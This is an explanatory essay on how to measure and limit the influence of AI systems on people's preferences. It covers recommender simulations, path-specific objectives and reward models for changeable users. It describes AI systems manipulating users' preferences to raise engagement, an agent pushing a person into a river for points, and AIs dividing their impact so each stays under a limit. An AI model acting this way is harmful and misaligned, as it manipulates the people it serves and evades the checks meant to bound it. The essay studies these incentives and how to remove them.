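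The usual measure of a product's worth to its users is the value of access, and most earlier work took $u(0, X)$ to be zero. If we put the TikTok averages into these formulas, $u(1, X)$ is −24 and $u(0, X)$ is −24 − 55 = −79. The average user would be $79 worse off as the only one without TikTok than in a month when nobody had it. Using TikTok reduces that loss to $24, so she uses it even though she would prefer it not to exist. This calculation is rough because students also have friends outside their campus. Respondents estimated that 60% of their mutual friends on Instagram were fellow college students.

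The researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps, where being left out should matter less. The value of the apps' existence was lower than the value of access but still clearly positive. This suggests that the questions themselves didn't cause the reversal for social media.

The averages are less certain than the reversal. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Those who refused probably liked the platforms more, since 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Students may also have doubted that the joint deactivation would happen. The researchers promised to carry it out only if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, but the panel they recruited from covered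 about 7% of undergraduates on average. Still, students in the Instagram survey put the chance at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely placed an even more negative value on the platform's existence, so disbelief probably didn't produce the result.

Someone can want a month without TikTok on campus without wishing that it had never existed. In a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that 33% of TikTok users in the study would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, far fewer than the 60% who would have paid for a joint four-week break. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first question was hypothetical and the second involved money.

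The study measured what students would pay, not what they consider right or wrong. It removed one platform from one campus and students could still use other platforms, so it doesn't show how they would value a world with no social media. But it does show why people who don't use a product are a poor stand-in for a world without it. Of the students who didn't use TikTok, 83% would have paid something for the others to leave, so the platform affected them too.

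People who never use a chatbot still read articles that others wrote with one and talk to people who take its advice. Suppose that three-quarters of the people in the invented example use AI, and that without any AI, support for the view in year 10 would have been 50% among both users and abstainers. With AI, support in year 10 is 59% among users and 55% among abstainers, or 58% overall. AI has therefore moved users by 9 points and abstainers by 5, but comparing the two groups shows only the 4-point difference between them. A control group in a field experiment has the same limitation, because its members also live in a world with AI.

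### Five companies and eight points

The estimated effect can be even smaller if the baseline removes only one system. Suppose that five companies with equal numbers of users offer chatbots that lean the same way, and that together they cause the whole 8-point gap. Suppose also that if one of them had never launched, three-quarters of its users would have gone to a rival and heard much the same answers, and the rest would have used no AI. Then only a quarter of that company's one-fifth share of the influence, or 5% of the total, would disappear, and the gap would fall from 8 points to 7.6.

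Each company can truthfully say that support would differ by only 0.4 points without it. But five such figures add up to 2 points, and the other 6 don't appear in any company's account. In general, if $n$ equal companies together cause a gap $G$, and a share $q$ of a company's users would have used no AI without it, then

$$\text{effect of removing one company} = \frac{qG}{n}, \qquad \text{sum over all companies} = qG$$

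Splitting the industry into more companies therefore reduces each one's measured effect without changing the sum. If everyone would have switched to a rival, $q$ is zero and no company has any measured effect, even though the gap is still 8 points. A regulator who allowed each company a shift of 5 points would approve all five.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* warns, on theoretical grounds, that a series of AIs could have a large impact together even if none of them does individually. Armstrong and Levinstein use this effect deliberately in one example, where people want to deflect an asteroid with a laser and two AIs, Alice and Bob, each supply one of the coordinates for aiming it. Each AI has to keep its impact low only in worlds where the other is switched off. The laser misses in those worlds anyway, so each can output the correct coordinate without breaking its limit. When both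 are on, the laser hits the asteroid.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose addressing unwanted joint effects by making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they output. They call this a patch for one problem and don't claim it rules out others. It also wouldn't help much with the five chatbots, which can push opinion the same way without taking any notice of one another.

The measured effect of a system thus depends on which other systems are running in the baseline. Alice seems to have no impact if Bob is off, but the outcome depends entirely on her if he is on. A chatbot company, by contrast, has a small effect while its rivals are there to take over its users, but if it had been the only company, it might have attracted most of their users and caused most of the 8-point shift. A regulator who wants to limit the total shift therefore has to measure it for all the systems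 together before dividing responsibility among the companies.

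## What happened when these baselines were applied to simulated users?

Researchers have applied two of the baselines directly to the preferences of simulated users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies the programs that choose what a platform shows each user. A program trained to keep users engaged over a long period can increase engagement by changing what they like, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others.

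Carroll and colleagues want designers to estimate these changes before releasing a system, and to penalize the suspicious ones. They list a few "safe shifts", courses that a user's preferences could take without much cause for worry, and measure how far a system departs from them, without trying to say which changes are good. They note that choosing safe shifts corresponds to choosing a baseline in research on side effects.

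### Two baselines and a distance

The first safe shift is no shift. It compares users with their own initial preferences, which makes it a starting-state baseline, and Carroll and colleagues call it "very crude". The second is the natural preference shift, the way a user's preferences would change without the system's influence. Ideally, the researchers would measure this in a user who could see all the content and choose freely from it. Nobody can collect that data, so they substitute a user who receives random recommendations. This is an inaction baseline with a random recommender as the default policy.

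They describe a user's preferences at step $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and the item the user chooses as another list, $x_t$. The user's engagement with the item is the product $x_t^\top u_t$. In the simulation, preferences and items are both directions on a circle, so engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for an item in the opposite direction. The distance from a baseline is

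$$D = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\left[\, x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}} \,\right]$$

where $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ stands for the preferences the user would have at that step on the baseline. In words, take the items that users chose from the system's recommendations and add up how much they valued them. Then subtract how much they would have valued the same items if they had the baseline preferences.

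Suppose a user starts at 130°, a system moves her to 270°, and she chooses an item at 270°. Her engagement is 1. With her initial preferences, it would have been the cosine of 140°, or about −0.77, so this step adds 1.77 to the distance. If she had instead chosen an item at 200°, halfway between her old and new preferences, her engagement would have been 0.34 with either set of preferences, and the distance would be zero. The formula therefore measures whether her choices would have suited her baseline preferences, which isn't quite the same as how far her preferences have moved.

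### Users who come to like what is convenient

To check their method, Carroll and colleagues had to know users' true preferences, which no platform can observe. They therefore wrote a program to play the users. In each round the recommender offers a feed, a mixture of items from around the circle, and the user picks one with probability

$$P(x) \propto P(x \text{ in the feed}) \cdot e^{\beta\, x^\top u}$$

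The larger $\beta$ is, the more consistently users pick items that match their preferences. Users then adjust those preferences by a rule adapted from an economic theory of how people choose what to like. They expect future feeds to contain even more of whatever was most common in the last one, so they lean towards preferences that such feeds would satisfy, while still giving some weight to what they like now.

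All the users start near 130°. Users become most consistent at 80° (where $\beta$ is 1) and 270° (where it is 4). By the formula above, a user who sees an even mixture of everything has an engagement of about 0.45 per item at 80° and about 0.86 at 270°. A system that looks ahead can therefore increase engagement by moving users to 270°, although most users drift the other way, towards 80°, under the random recommender. Carroll and colleagues deliberately designed the simulation so that manipulation would benefit such a system, and they acknowledge that not every real platform is like this.

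The researchers trained two kinds of recommender, each with and without a penalty on both distances. A myopic recommender maximizes only its reward in the current round, while a long-horizon one also takes later rounds into account. The first three rows of the table give the value of the items that users chose, judged by three sets of preferences. Subtracting these values gives the distances in the last two rows. Here the researchers used the exact rules of the simulated users for both training and scoring.

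| | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | Long-horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement (current preferences) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Same items, initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Same items, natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum of the three | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |
| Distance from initial preferences | 3.72 | 7.57 | 2.59 | −0.93 |
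| Distance from natural shift | 3.70 | 8.58 | 3.10 | 0.71 |

The long-horizon system without a penalty got the most engagement and drove its users' preferences into one narrow region of the circle, far from where they had started. The items users now chose were worth about zero by their initial preferences and less than zero by their natural preferences. The myopic system had no incentive to change users' preferences, but it still pushed them in the same direction, though less strongly.

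With the penalty, the long-horizon system kept users much closer to both baselines, but its engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though it might matter more to a platform that depends on advertising. The penalty raised engagement for the myopic system. This is probably not a general benefit, because penalized myopic systems optimize the combined score one step at a time, which the researchers say makes their behavior somewhat arbitrary.

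The distance in the last column is oddly negative (−0.93) because users of this system chose items that would have suited their initial preferences better than their current ones. A negative distance turns the penalty into a bonus, so the system was rewarded for offering people what they used to like. Carroll and colleagues don't want a system that acts to keep preferences static, and they added the natural-shift baseline partly to hedge against this. But they trained with both baselines at once, so the results don't show what either would do alone.

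### What the 16.05 is worth

The sum is an unreliable measure of success because the penalized system was trained to raise it. Call the three values in the table $r$, $r_0$ and $r_{\text{nat}}$. If designers subtract one third of each distance from engagement, they get

$$r - \tfrac{1}{3}(r - r_0) - \tfrac{1}{3}(r - r_{\text{nat}}) = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(r + r_0 + r_{\text{nat}})$$

This is the sum from the table divided by three. Carroll and colleagues gave the three values equal weight in training, so apart from a slight discount on later rounds, the long-horizon system maximized the same quantity they then used to judge it. The rise from 6.33 to 16.05 shows that the training worked, but to conclude that the users were better off, we would need some reason to think that the sum measures what is good for them. Carroll and others took up that question in a later paper.

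The two systems without a penalty provide a fairer test, since neither was trained on the sum. The long-horizon system does better than the myopic one on engagement but worse on the sum. The large shift it causes in users' preferences therefore showed up in the sum, whereas a comparison on engagement alone would have favoured it. The result is meaningful, but the test was easy because the researchers had placed the most profitable preferences 140° away from where the users began.

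A real platform would have to estimate all this from what users click. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten rounds each and checked it on another 2,500. The network received only the feeds and the users' choices as input, and it learned to estimate each user's preferences at the next step. The researchers then used it to simulate how users would respond to new recommenders. The next table shows long-horizon systems trained entirely on these simulated responses. Each system was scored twice, once with the true rules and once with the network's estimates.

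| | No penalty, true | No penalty, estimated | Penalty, true | Penalty, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 6.40 | 6.49 | 5.48 | 5.78 |
| Same items, initial preferences | −1.24 | −0.80 | 5.61 | 4.94 |
| Same items, natural preferences | −1.83 | 1.48 | 4.43 | 4.41 |
| Sum | 3.36 | 7.17 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalized system scores better under both scorings, which is the result Carroll and colleagues emphasize. The estimates are close to the truth for that system, but they more than double the sum for the system without a penalty. Most of that error comes from the natural preference shift, where the estimate has the wrong sign. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 5, the system without a penalty would have passed on the estimates but failed on the true values.

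This baseline is the hardest to estimate, since it describes preferences that the users never had. For a user whom a recommender has already influenced, the researchers have to infer her initial preferences from her later clicks and then simulate a different history starting from those preferences. In a separate check, they found this kind of estimate somewhat less accurate than the others.

They also gave the network help that a real platform might lack. First, they gave it the rule by which users choose items. A moderately wrong rule did little harm, but a less accurate one made the results worse. Second, in half of the 10,000 histories, the older recommender had shown an even mixture of everything 80% of the time, so the data contained many feeds like those of the random recommender. A platform that has always personalized its feeds would have little such data.

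### A random feed still has contents

A random recommender removes the ranking of items but doesn't change which items are available. In the simulation, the items are spread evenly around the circle. On a real platform, a random feed would show more of whatever people upload most. Simulated users expect each kind of item to appear in future feeds in proportion to the cube of its share in the last one. If a library were 60% one kind of item and 40% another, they would expect about 77% and 23%, and adapt their preferences to that expectation. The "natural" shift would largely reflect the library, and if AI wrote part of the library, the supposedly AI-free baseline would include some of AI's influence.

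Another reason the random feed is a poor stand-in for having no recommender is that the simulated users have to choose something in every round. Real people who saw a random feed would often close the app. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who know that content influences them and decide whether to engage with it. It shows mathematically and in numerical experiments that such users can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions by consuming less. These users are also invented, but the finding suggests that results from users who can't leave may exaggerate how much a recommender can influence people.

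The random recommender is at least easy to define, because the items exist before anyone ranks them. A chatbot writes its own answers, so the equivalent baseline would be random text, which doesn't represent what life would be like without the chatbot.

### Taking away the gain instead of adding a penalty

The penalized recommender still has an incentive to influence its users' preferences. Users tend to choose what they currently like, so the system scores higher if it can steer them toward preferences that lead to choices that also score well under the two baselines. With the method of Farquhar and colleagues, mentioned earlier as a way to prevent offsetting, a system gains nothing by steering preferences in any direction.

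Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why it may be hard to specify a reward for what they call a delicate state. For example, people may disagree about how to rank its possible values, as with political views, or the law may forbid deliberately influencing it, as with the market price of an asset.

Their method relies on causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) proved that an agent can have an incentive to control something only if one or more arrows lead from its decision to that thing, and from there to its reward. For example, a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online may have an incentive to control attendance, which depends on the decision and affects test results, but can't have an incentive to control whether students fall ill, because the decision doesn't affect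 illness.

A comment under the blog post *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes a case small enough to calculate. A recommender lines up five posts, each of which the user reaches by clicking a link, and its reward is the number of clicks. The user clicks on a cat post with a chance of 50% and leaves otherwise. She clicks on a first panda post with a chance of only 40%, but that post changes her opinion of pandas, and she then clicks on every further one. The diagram has two paths:

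$$\text{posts} \to \text{opinion of pandas} \to \text{clicks} \qquad\qquad \text{posts} \to \text{clicks}$$

Farquhar and colleagues keep the second path and cut the first when they calculate the reward. If $a$ is the agent's action, $\bar a$ the default action and $Z$ the delicate state, an ordinary agent maximizes $\mathcal{U}(a, Z_a)$, its reward with the opinion that its own action produces. Their agent maximizes

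$$\mathcal{U}(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

its reward with the opinion that the default action would have produced. They call this a path-specific objective. In this example, suppose that her opinion of pandas wouldn't change after the default action.

| Posts | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if her opinion hadn't changed |
|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

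The ordinary agent shows pandas and the path-specific agent shows cats. The path-specific agent gives up no reward to protect the user's opinion, because its objective doesn't count the extra clicks that her new opinion would bring.

The agent also loses nothing if her opinion changes anyway. Suppose the chance of a click on the first panda post were 60%. Five panda posts would then be worth 1.38 clicks even with her original opinion, compared with 0.97 for cats. The agent would show her pandas because she already liked them well enough, and her opinion would change as a by-product.

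### Where the default course starts

To use the method, designers have to decide how the delicate state would have developed by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways.

| Default course | How designers obtain it | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Default policy | Simulate a trusted policy and see where the delicate state goes | They can simulate the whole system well |
| Rule for the state | Forecast the state from its present value, without simulating a policy | They know how it usually changes |
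| Fixed state | Assume it stays as it is | They expect little change |

They consider the first the most principled. In all three, the default course must not depend on the agent's own decision, even indirectly. If a news company estimated its readers' default beliefs by surveying them after they had seen the day's recommendations, the recommender could again gain by changing those beliefs.

A wrong default does less damage in a path-specific objective than a wrong baseline does in a penalty. If designers penalize distance from a badly estimated no-AI path, the system has an incentive to push opinion towards the wrong estimate. If the default in a path-specific objective is wrong, the system chooses articles for readers whose beliefs differ slightly from those of the real readers. The recommendations get worse, but the system still has no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

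In a small test world, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10 points. If the person's position is the delicate state, the agent gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long way.

Farquhar and colleagues then made the agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. After that, it took the short path, because the default course is recalculated from the present at each decision and the person was already in the river. The stepwise inaction baseline also restarts from the present, so it too gives the agent no reason to make amends. The agent had no way to pull the person out in this test, and the objective wouldn't have rewarded it for doing so. A recommender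 that had accidentally shifted its readers' beliefs last year would likewise take their present beliefs as the starting point.

The method also requires estimates of path-specific effects. Farquhar and colleagues cite a proof that, beyond a single time step, experiments can't determine these effects without further assumptions. Researchers would need to know how a reader responds to tomorrow's articles when she has seen today's but holds the beliefs she would have had without them. Such a reader can be constructed in a simulator, but a platform can only estimate how she would behave.

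### Readers who like whatever they see

For a larger test, Farquhar and colleagues reused a simulation from earlier research, with ten types of user and ten types of article. A recommender earns a point for each click. Users who click become more active, and all users become more interested in the types of article they see. From time to time, copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful ones. This favours recommenders that have made their users more predictable, even though no recommender plans ahead.

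The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the platform, because they thought a recommender may win loyalty through good service. They changed the score that determines which recommenders get copied, so that it counted the clicks each recommender would have received if its users had their default preferences. They tried all three kinds of default course, with a random recommender as the default policy, and ran everything 100 times.

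All three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the random default doing slightly best. Recommendations were about as accurate as before, and loyalty still grew as it had, so the method did not interfere with the influence it was meant to allow. The method added less than 15% to the training time.

Preferences still drifted under every version. A recommender that predicts well shows people more of what they like, and in this simulation people grow more interested in whatever they see. Even a completely random recommender caused some drift, so the "natural" preference shift under random recommendations can be partly an effect of the recommendations.

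This is why Farquhar and colleagues require the delicate state to be stable against unintended influence. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. A path-specific objective removes an agent's incentive to look for ways to influence the state, but it doesn't protect a state that the agent could also change by accident.

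Designers can show that a state is unstable by finding one ordinary behaviour that does harm, but they can't easily prove that a state is stable. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a plausible way for political beliefs to be unstable. The articles that most interest a reader, given what she already believes, may be the ones that would radicalize her. A recommender that offers her the most interesting articles would then radicalize her, even though it gains nothing from the change.

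Armstrong and Gorman had made a similar objection to the version by Carey and colleagues. In their example, an algorithm in a mobile game chooses an opponent for each new player. One opponent has a flashy, expensive sword that is no better than a plain one, and players who lose to this opponent may overrate the sword and buy it. Designers could credit the algorithm only with the purchases that players would make with their original ranking of the swords, while still letting the credit depend on what else players learn about the game from the match. Armstrong and Gorman argue that if this learning is correlated with how players rank the swords, the algorithm can come to behave as if it were manipulating the ranking on purpose. One of the researchers behind the original method replied that they agreed an algorithm can influence something without having an incentive to, and that they had changed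 their terminology to make this clearer.

Cutting the path can also remove influence that people want. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tried path-specific objectives in two very simple games. In the first, a weak agent can defend its position to make an opponent think it is strong and not attack. When the researchers removed the opponent's reaction from the agent's reward during training, the agent learned to retreat honestly when it was weak. In the second game, one agent sees a number and reports it to another, which bets on it. The reporting agent's reward depends only on that bet. With that path cut, every report brought the same reward, so the reporting agent learned nothing and the betting agent got no useful information. A different method, which rejects any policy it finds deceptive, kept the agents in both games honest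 and useful.

Much of what people want from a chatbot is like the second game. Someone who asks whether a charity does any good wants the answer to change her beliefs. If developers treated all her beliefs as delicate, the system would have no incentive to inform her. They would have to separate the beliefs it should inform from the values it should leave alone, which is hard to do for a question about how animals suffer on farms.

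### A limit without a fixed baseline

Tests of either method on real users or on language models are hard to find, even for 2025 and 2026. The newer work is mostly theory and simulation. Kanwal and Tran, for instance, propose a limit on how far a system may move a person's preferences, but report no experiment. They write the preferences at time $t$ as $\theta_t$, the system's policy as $\pi$ and the baseline policy as $\pi_0$, and define the divergence as

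$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

where $d$ is some measure of distance. A system is acceptable only if the divergences add up to no more than a fixed budget and each one stays below a maximum.

The second condition is meant to limit the speed of change, but $\Delta(t)$ is the total gap accumulated by time $t$. If AI adds 0.8 points of support for a view each year, the gap is 1.6 points after two years. The AI would exceed a 1-point limit in the second year even though its yearly influence hadn't grown. To limit speed, the rule would have to cap how much the gap changes from one year to the next. The formula also compares averages, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel out, and a system that made a population more divided might show no divergence.

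Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline policy open because they think the right choice depends on the setting. Minimal intervention could work in some cases, while in education a human tutor might be a better comparison. A chatbot that teaches a child history could change her views a great deal compared with no lessons, but hardly at all compared with a human teacher who covers the same material. It could therefore exceed the limit under the first baseline and stay within it under the second.

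## Should AI serve the values people would have had without it?

In the recommender simulation, designers used baselines to measure how far a system had shifted its users' preferences. A baseline can also serve as the standard for judging the AI's behavior. When a person's preferences change, designers have to decide which preferences the AI should satisfy, and one option is those the person would have had without the AI.

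Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If designers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but her earlier self might be horrified.

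### A model of a person who changes

Standard reinforcement learning uses one fixed reward function to represent what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues instead use a family of reward functions $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's "cognitive state". This state includes anything that affects how they judge the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change the outside world and $\theta$. Each reward function can also score events that happen while the person is in a different state, much as a sober person can have views about what her friends should do when she is drunk.

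To define influence, the researchers use the inaction baseline. Let $\xi^\theta$ be the sequence of cognitive states that a person passes through. An AI with policy $\pi$ influences the person if

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person.

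This definition also covers accidental influence. An AI rewarded only for acting at random would count as having an incentive to influence people if its behaviour happened to change them, even though it gains nothing from the change. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because accidental influence can also do harm. The definition has no threshold, so even a tiny departure from the natural course counts.

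### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob's two states assign these points to each step:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

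Natural Bob never wants to see this content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, but Bob as a conspiracy theorist always wants to see it. No policy is best by both standards, so designers have to choose one standard or find a compromise.

One option is to judge each step by the state Bob is in at the time, which the researchers call real-time reward:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

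The horizon $H$ is the number of steps the AI takes into account. If Bob starts in his natural state, doing nothing earns 10 points a step. Showing him conspiracy theories loses 100 points the first time and earns 100 each time after that.

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

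Whenever the horizon is longer than two steps, the AI therefore does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximize total clicks have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user likes at that moment.

A stronger initial objection only delays the result. If the first push costs $c$ points, doing nothing earns $a$ per step and each later push earns $b$, with $b$ larger than $a$, influence pays when

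$$-c + b(H-1) > aH, \qquad \text{or} \qquad H > \frac{b+c}{b-a}$$

If natural Bob objected a hundred times as strongly, with $c$ at 10,000, the AI would still turn him into a conspiracy theorist at any horizon of 113 steps or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for deterministic environments in which the AI can permanently move a person to a new state. If that state brings a higher average reward in the long run, influencing the person is always optimal over a long enough horizon.

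A recommendation system with a short horizon has no reason to avoid clickbait, because the click comes immediately and the reader loses trust in the recommendations only later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. But a longer horizon may let a system learn slower ways to influence people, such as making them addicted.

Someone might defend real-time reward by saying that if becoming a conspiracy theorist were that bad, natural Bob would have given it a lower score. The researchers reply that Bob would then be voting strategically. If natural Bob could lower his score to outweigh the later gains, conspiracy-theorist Bob could raise his to compensate, and they could keep adjusting their scores forever.

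They also describe a case in which a person prefers inaction to influence in both her original and influenced states, but real-time reward still favors influence. She gives inaction 5 points and influence 0 in her original state, and 25 and 20 in her influenced state. Over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50 points. If the AI influences her for nine steps and then stops, it earns $0 + 8 \times 20 + 25 = 185$. It chooses influence only because she scores everything higher once influenced. So part of the problem with real-time reward is that it adds up scores from different states as if they were on the same scale, which is a problem whether or not we dislike conspiracy theories.

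### Keeping to someone's first preferences

Designers could instead judge every step by the person's initial preferences:

$$U_{\text{IR}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

This turns the starting-state baseline into a standard for the AI's conduct. If designers learn Bob's preferences while he is in his natural state, the AI leaves him alone, but if they learn them after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he returned to his natural state by chance, the AI would make him a conspiracy theorist again, because it ignores what he wants now. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

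A therapy chatbot could do something similar in a less dramatic way. Suppose developers learn the preferences of a user called Charlie while he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot then encourages those ways of thinking, even if Charlie would soon have begun to question them on his own.

One possible remedy is to ask people again from time to time. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) proposes a version of this for whole populations, with regular votes or other ways of collecting people's preferences, followed by updates to the models. This would help when views change for reasons unrelated to AI. Like restarting the baseline after a referendum, it helps less when AI has already changed people's views, because once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants to keep seeing conspiracy theories.

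### Following the natural course

The natural-shifts objective judges each step by the preferences the person would probably have had at that time if the AI had done nothing:

$$U_{\text{nat}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} \mathbb{P}(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

It avoids locking Bob in. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist and the AI does nothing, he returns to his natural state after one step. The AI therefore shows him conspiracy theories only in the first step, when he would still have wanted them without its influence.

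However, an AI judged by people's uninfluenced preferences can still have a reason to influence them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. Left to himself, he never tries. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, which would satisfy his uninfluenced preference, but he would then dislike living as a poet.

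Without the AI, Derek would go on wanting to be a poet, so the natural-shifts objective scores every step by that ambition. Carroll and colleagues assume that once Derek is a poet, he values that life at −10 points per step. Suppose that the Derek who still wanted to be a poet would value it at 10. After ten steps as a poet, the AI has earned 100 points for a life that Derek now rates at −100. The AI caused his change of mind by giving him the life his earlier self wanted, though it gains nothing from the change.

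The initial-reward objective has the same result, since Derek starts out ambitious. Real-time reward does better, because the AI loses points when Derek is unhappy. The researchers consider the push towards poetry undesirable, though they acknowledge that readers may judge such cases differently. One could reasonably disagree with them about Derek, because he wanted to be a poet even at the cost of his happiness.

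The natural-shifts objective is harder to defend in the case of clickbait. If the AI's default is to show ordinary news, the reader in the baseline never becomes disillusioned and would still find a misleading headline attractive. The objective therefore rewards the AI for showing clickbait at every step, even long after the real reader has stopped trusting its recommendations. It leaves out the damage to her trust because it leaves out the AI's effect on her preferences.

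The probabilities in the formula can also lead the AI to serve values a person no longer holds. Suppose that without the AI, a woman would have had a 40% chance of being a vegetarian by now. In each possible state, a meal she would approve of scores 10 and any other meal scores −10. Weighted by probability, a meat dish scores $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$, and a vegetarian dish scores −2. The AI keeps ordering meat, even if she has become a vegetarian on her doctor's advice. To avoid this, designers would need to know what would have happened in her particular case, as with the human who knocks over a vase in one case out of ten.

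Even an AI that knew the natural course perfectly would get no extra reward for helping people develop beyond it. If Charlie would never have questioned his unhealthy thinking on his own, the chatbot has no incentive to help him do so. Yet people may use a therapy chatbot because they want to change.

### A ban on influence, and a unanimity rule

Since judging by uninfluenced preferences can still reward influence, designers could forbid influence directly. The constrained real-time objective maximizes $U_{\text{RT}}$ but allows only policies for which

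$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

This constraint protects both Bob and Derek, but it leaves the AI little to do. Carroll and colleagues work out the best policy in five examples, and in all of them the constrained AI does nothing, if we count showing ordinary news as doing nothing in the clickbait example. An AI that booked flights without affecting anyone's preferences could still meet the constraint. But a person's cognitive state can include beliefs, so an AI that corrected someone's mistake about vaccines might not. The researchers think a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change in someone's reward function, but they doubt designers can reliably separate the two.

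They also propose a rule that allows some influence. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect when state $\theta$ judges every step. The rule requires

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $\Theta$ contains every cognitive state that some policy of the AI could bring about. In other words, everyone the person could become must consider the AI at least as good as its absence. Among the policies that pass, designers pick one that they can't improve for any state without making it worse for another. The researchers call the complete objective ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability".

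For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI could persuade Taylor to take up either career. Taylor would then prefer that career to the other, but in every possible state Taylor would rank remaining stuck as the worst outcome. The ban on influence would leave Taylor stuck, whereas the rule permits the AI to encourage either career but doesn't determine which one it should encourage.

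Bob judges the policies differently in different states. Over five steps, natural Bob gives inaction 50 points and takes off 110 for every step in which the AI shows conspiracy theories, so he vetoes any policy that includes them. Bob as a conspiracy theorist would give 500 points to constant exposure and −500 to inaction, but this larger difference doesn't count because the rule never compares scores across states. The rule therefore avoids the problem with real-time reward, in which the person who gave higher scores got their way.

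The rule favors inaction, though. Inaction always passes because the rule compares it with itself, while a single objection can block anything else, even an objection from a state that the person never enters. This suggests that a more persuasive AI would face more vetoes, because it could change people in more ways. Kanwal and Tran conclude that looking for policies acceptable to every possible preference makes alignment trivial unless designers add some standard for judging changes in preference.

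The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a less demanding test for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices. People should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it happens. The test doesn't consider states that never occur. Bob would object beforehand and Derek afterwards, so neither push would pass.

The table shows what all eight objectives in the paper lead the AI to do, including four that don't use a baseline.

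| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Bob, starting in his natural state | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's current ones | Influences him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Influences him | Influences him until the last step |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, with a horizon of one step | Leaves him alone | Influences him |
| Privileged reward | Those of one state that designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
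| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Leaves him alone | Influences him |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had | Leaves him alone | Influences him |
| Constrained real-time | Current ones, with influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| ParetoUD | Those of every reachable state | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

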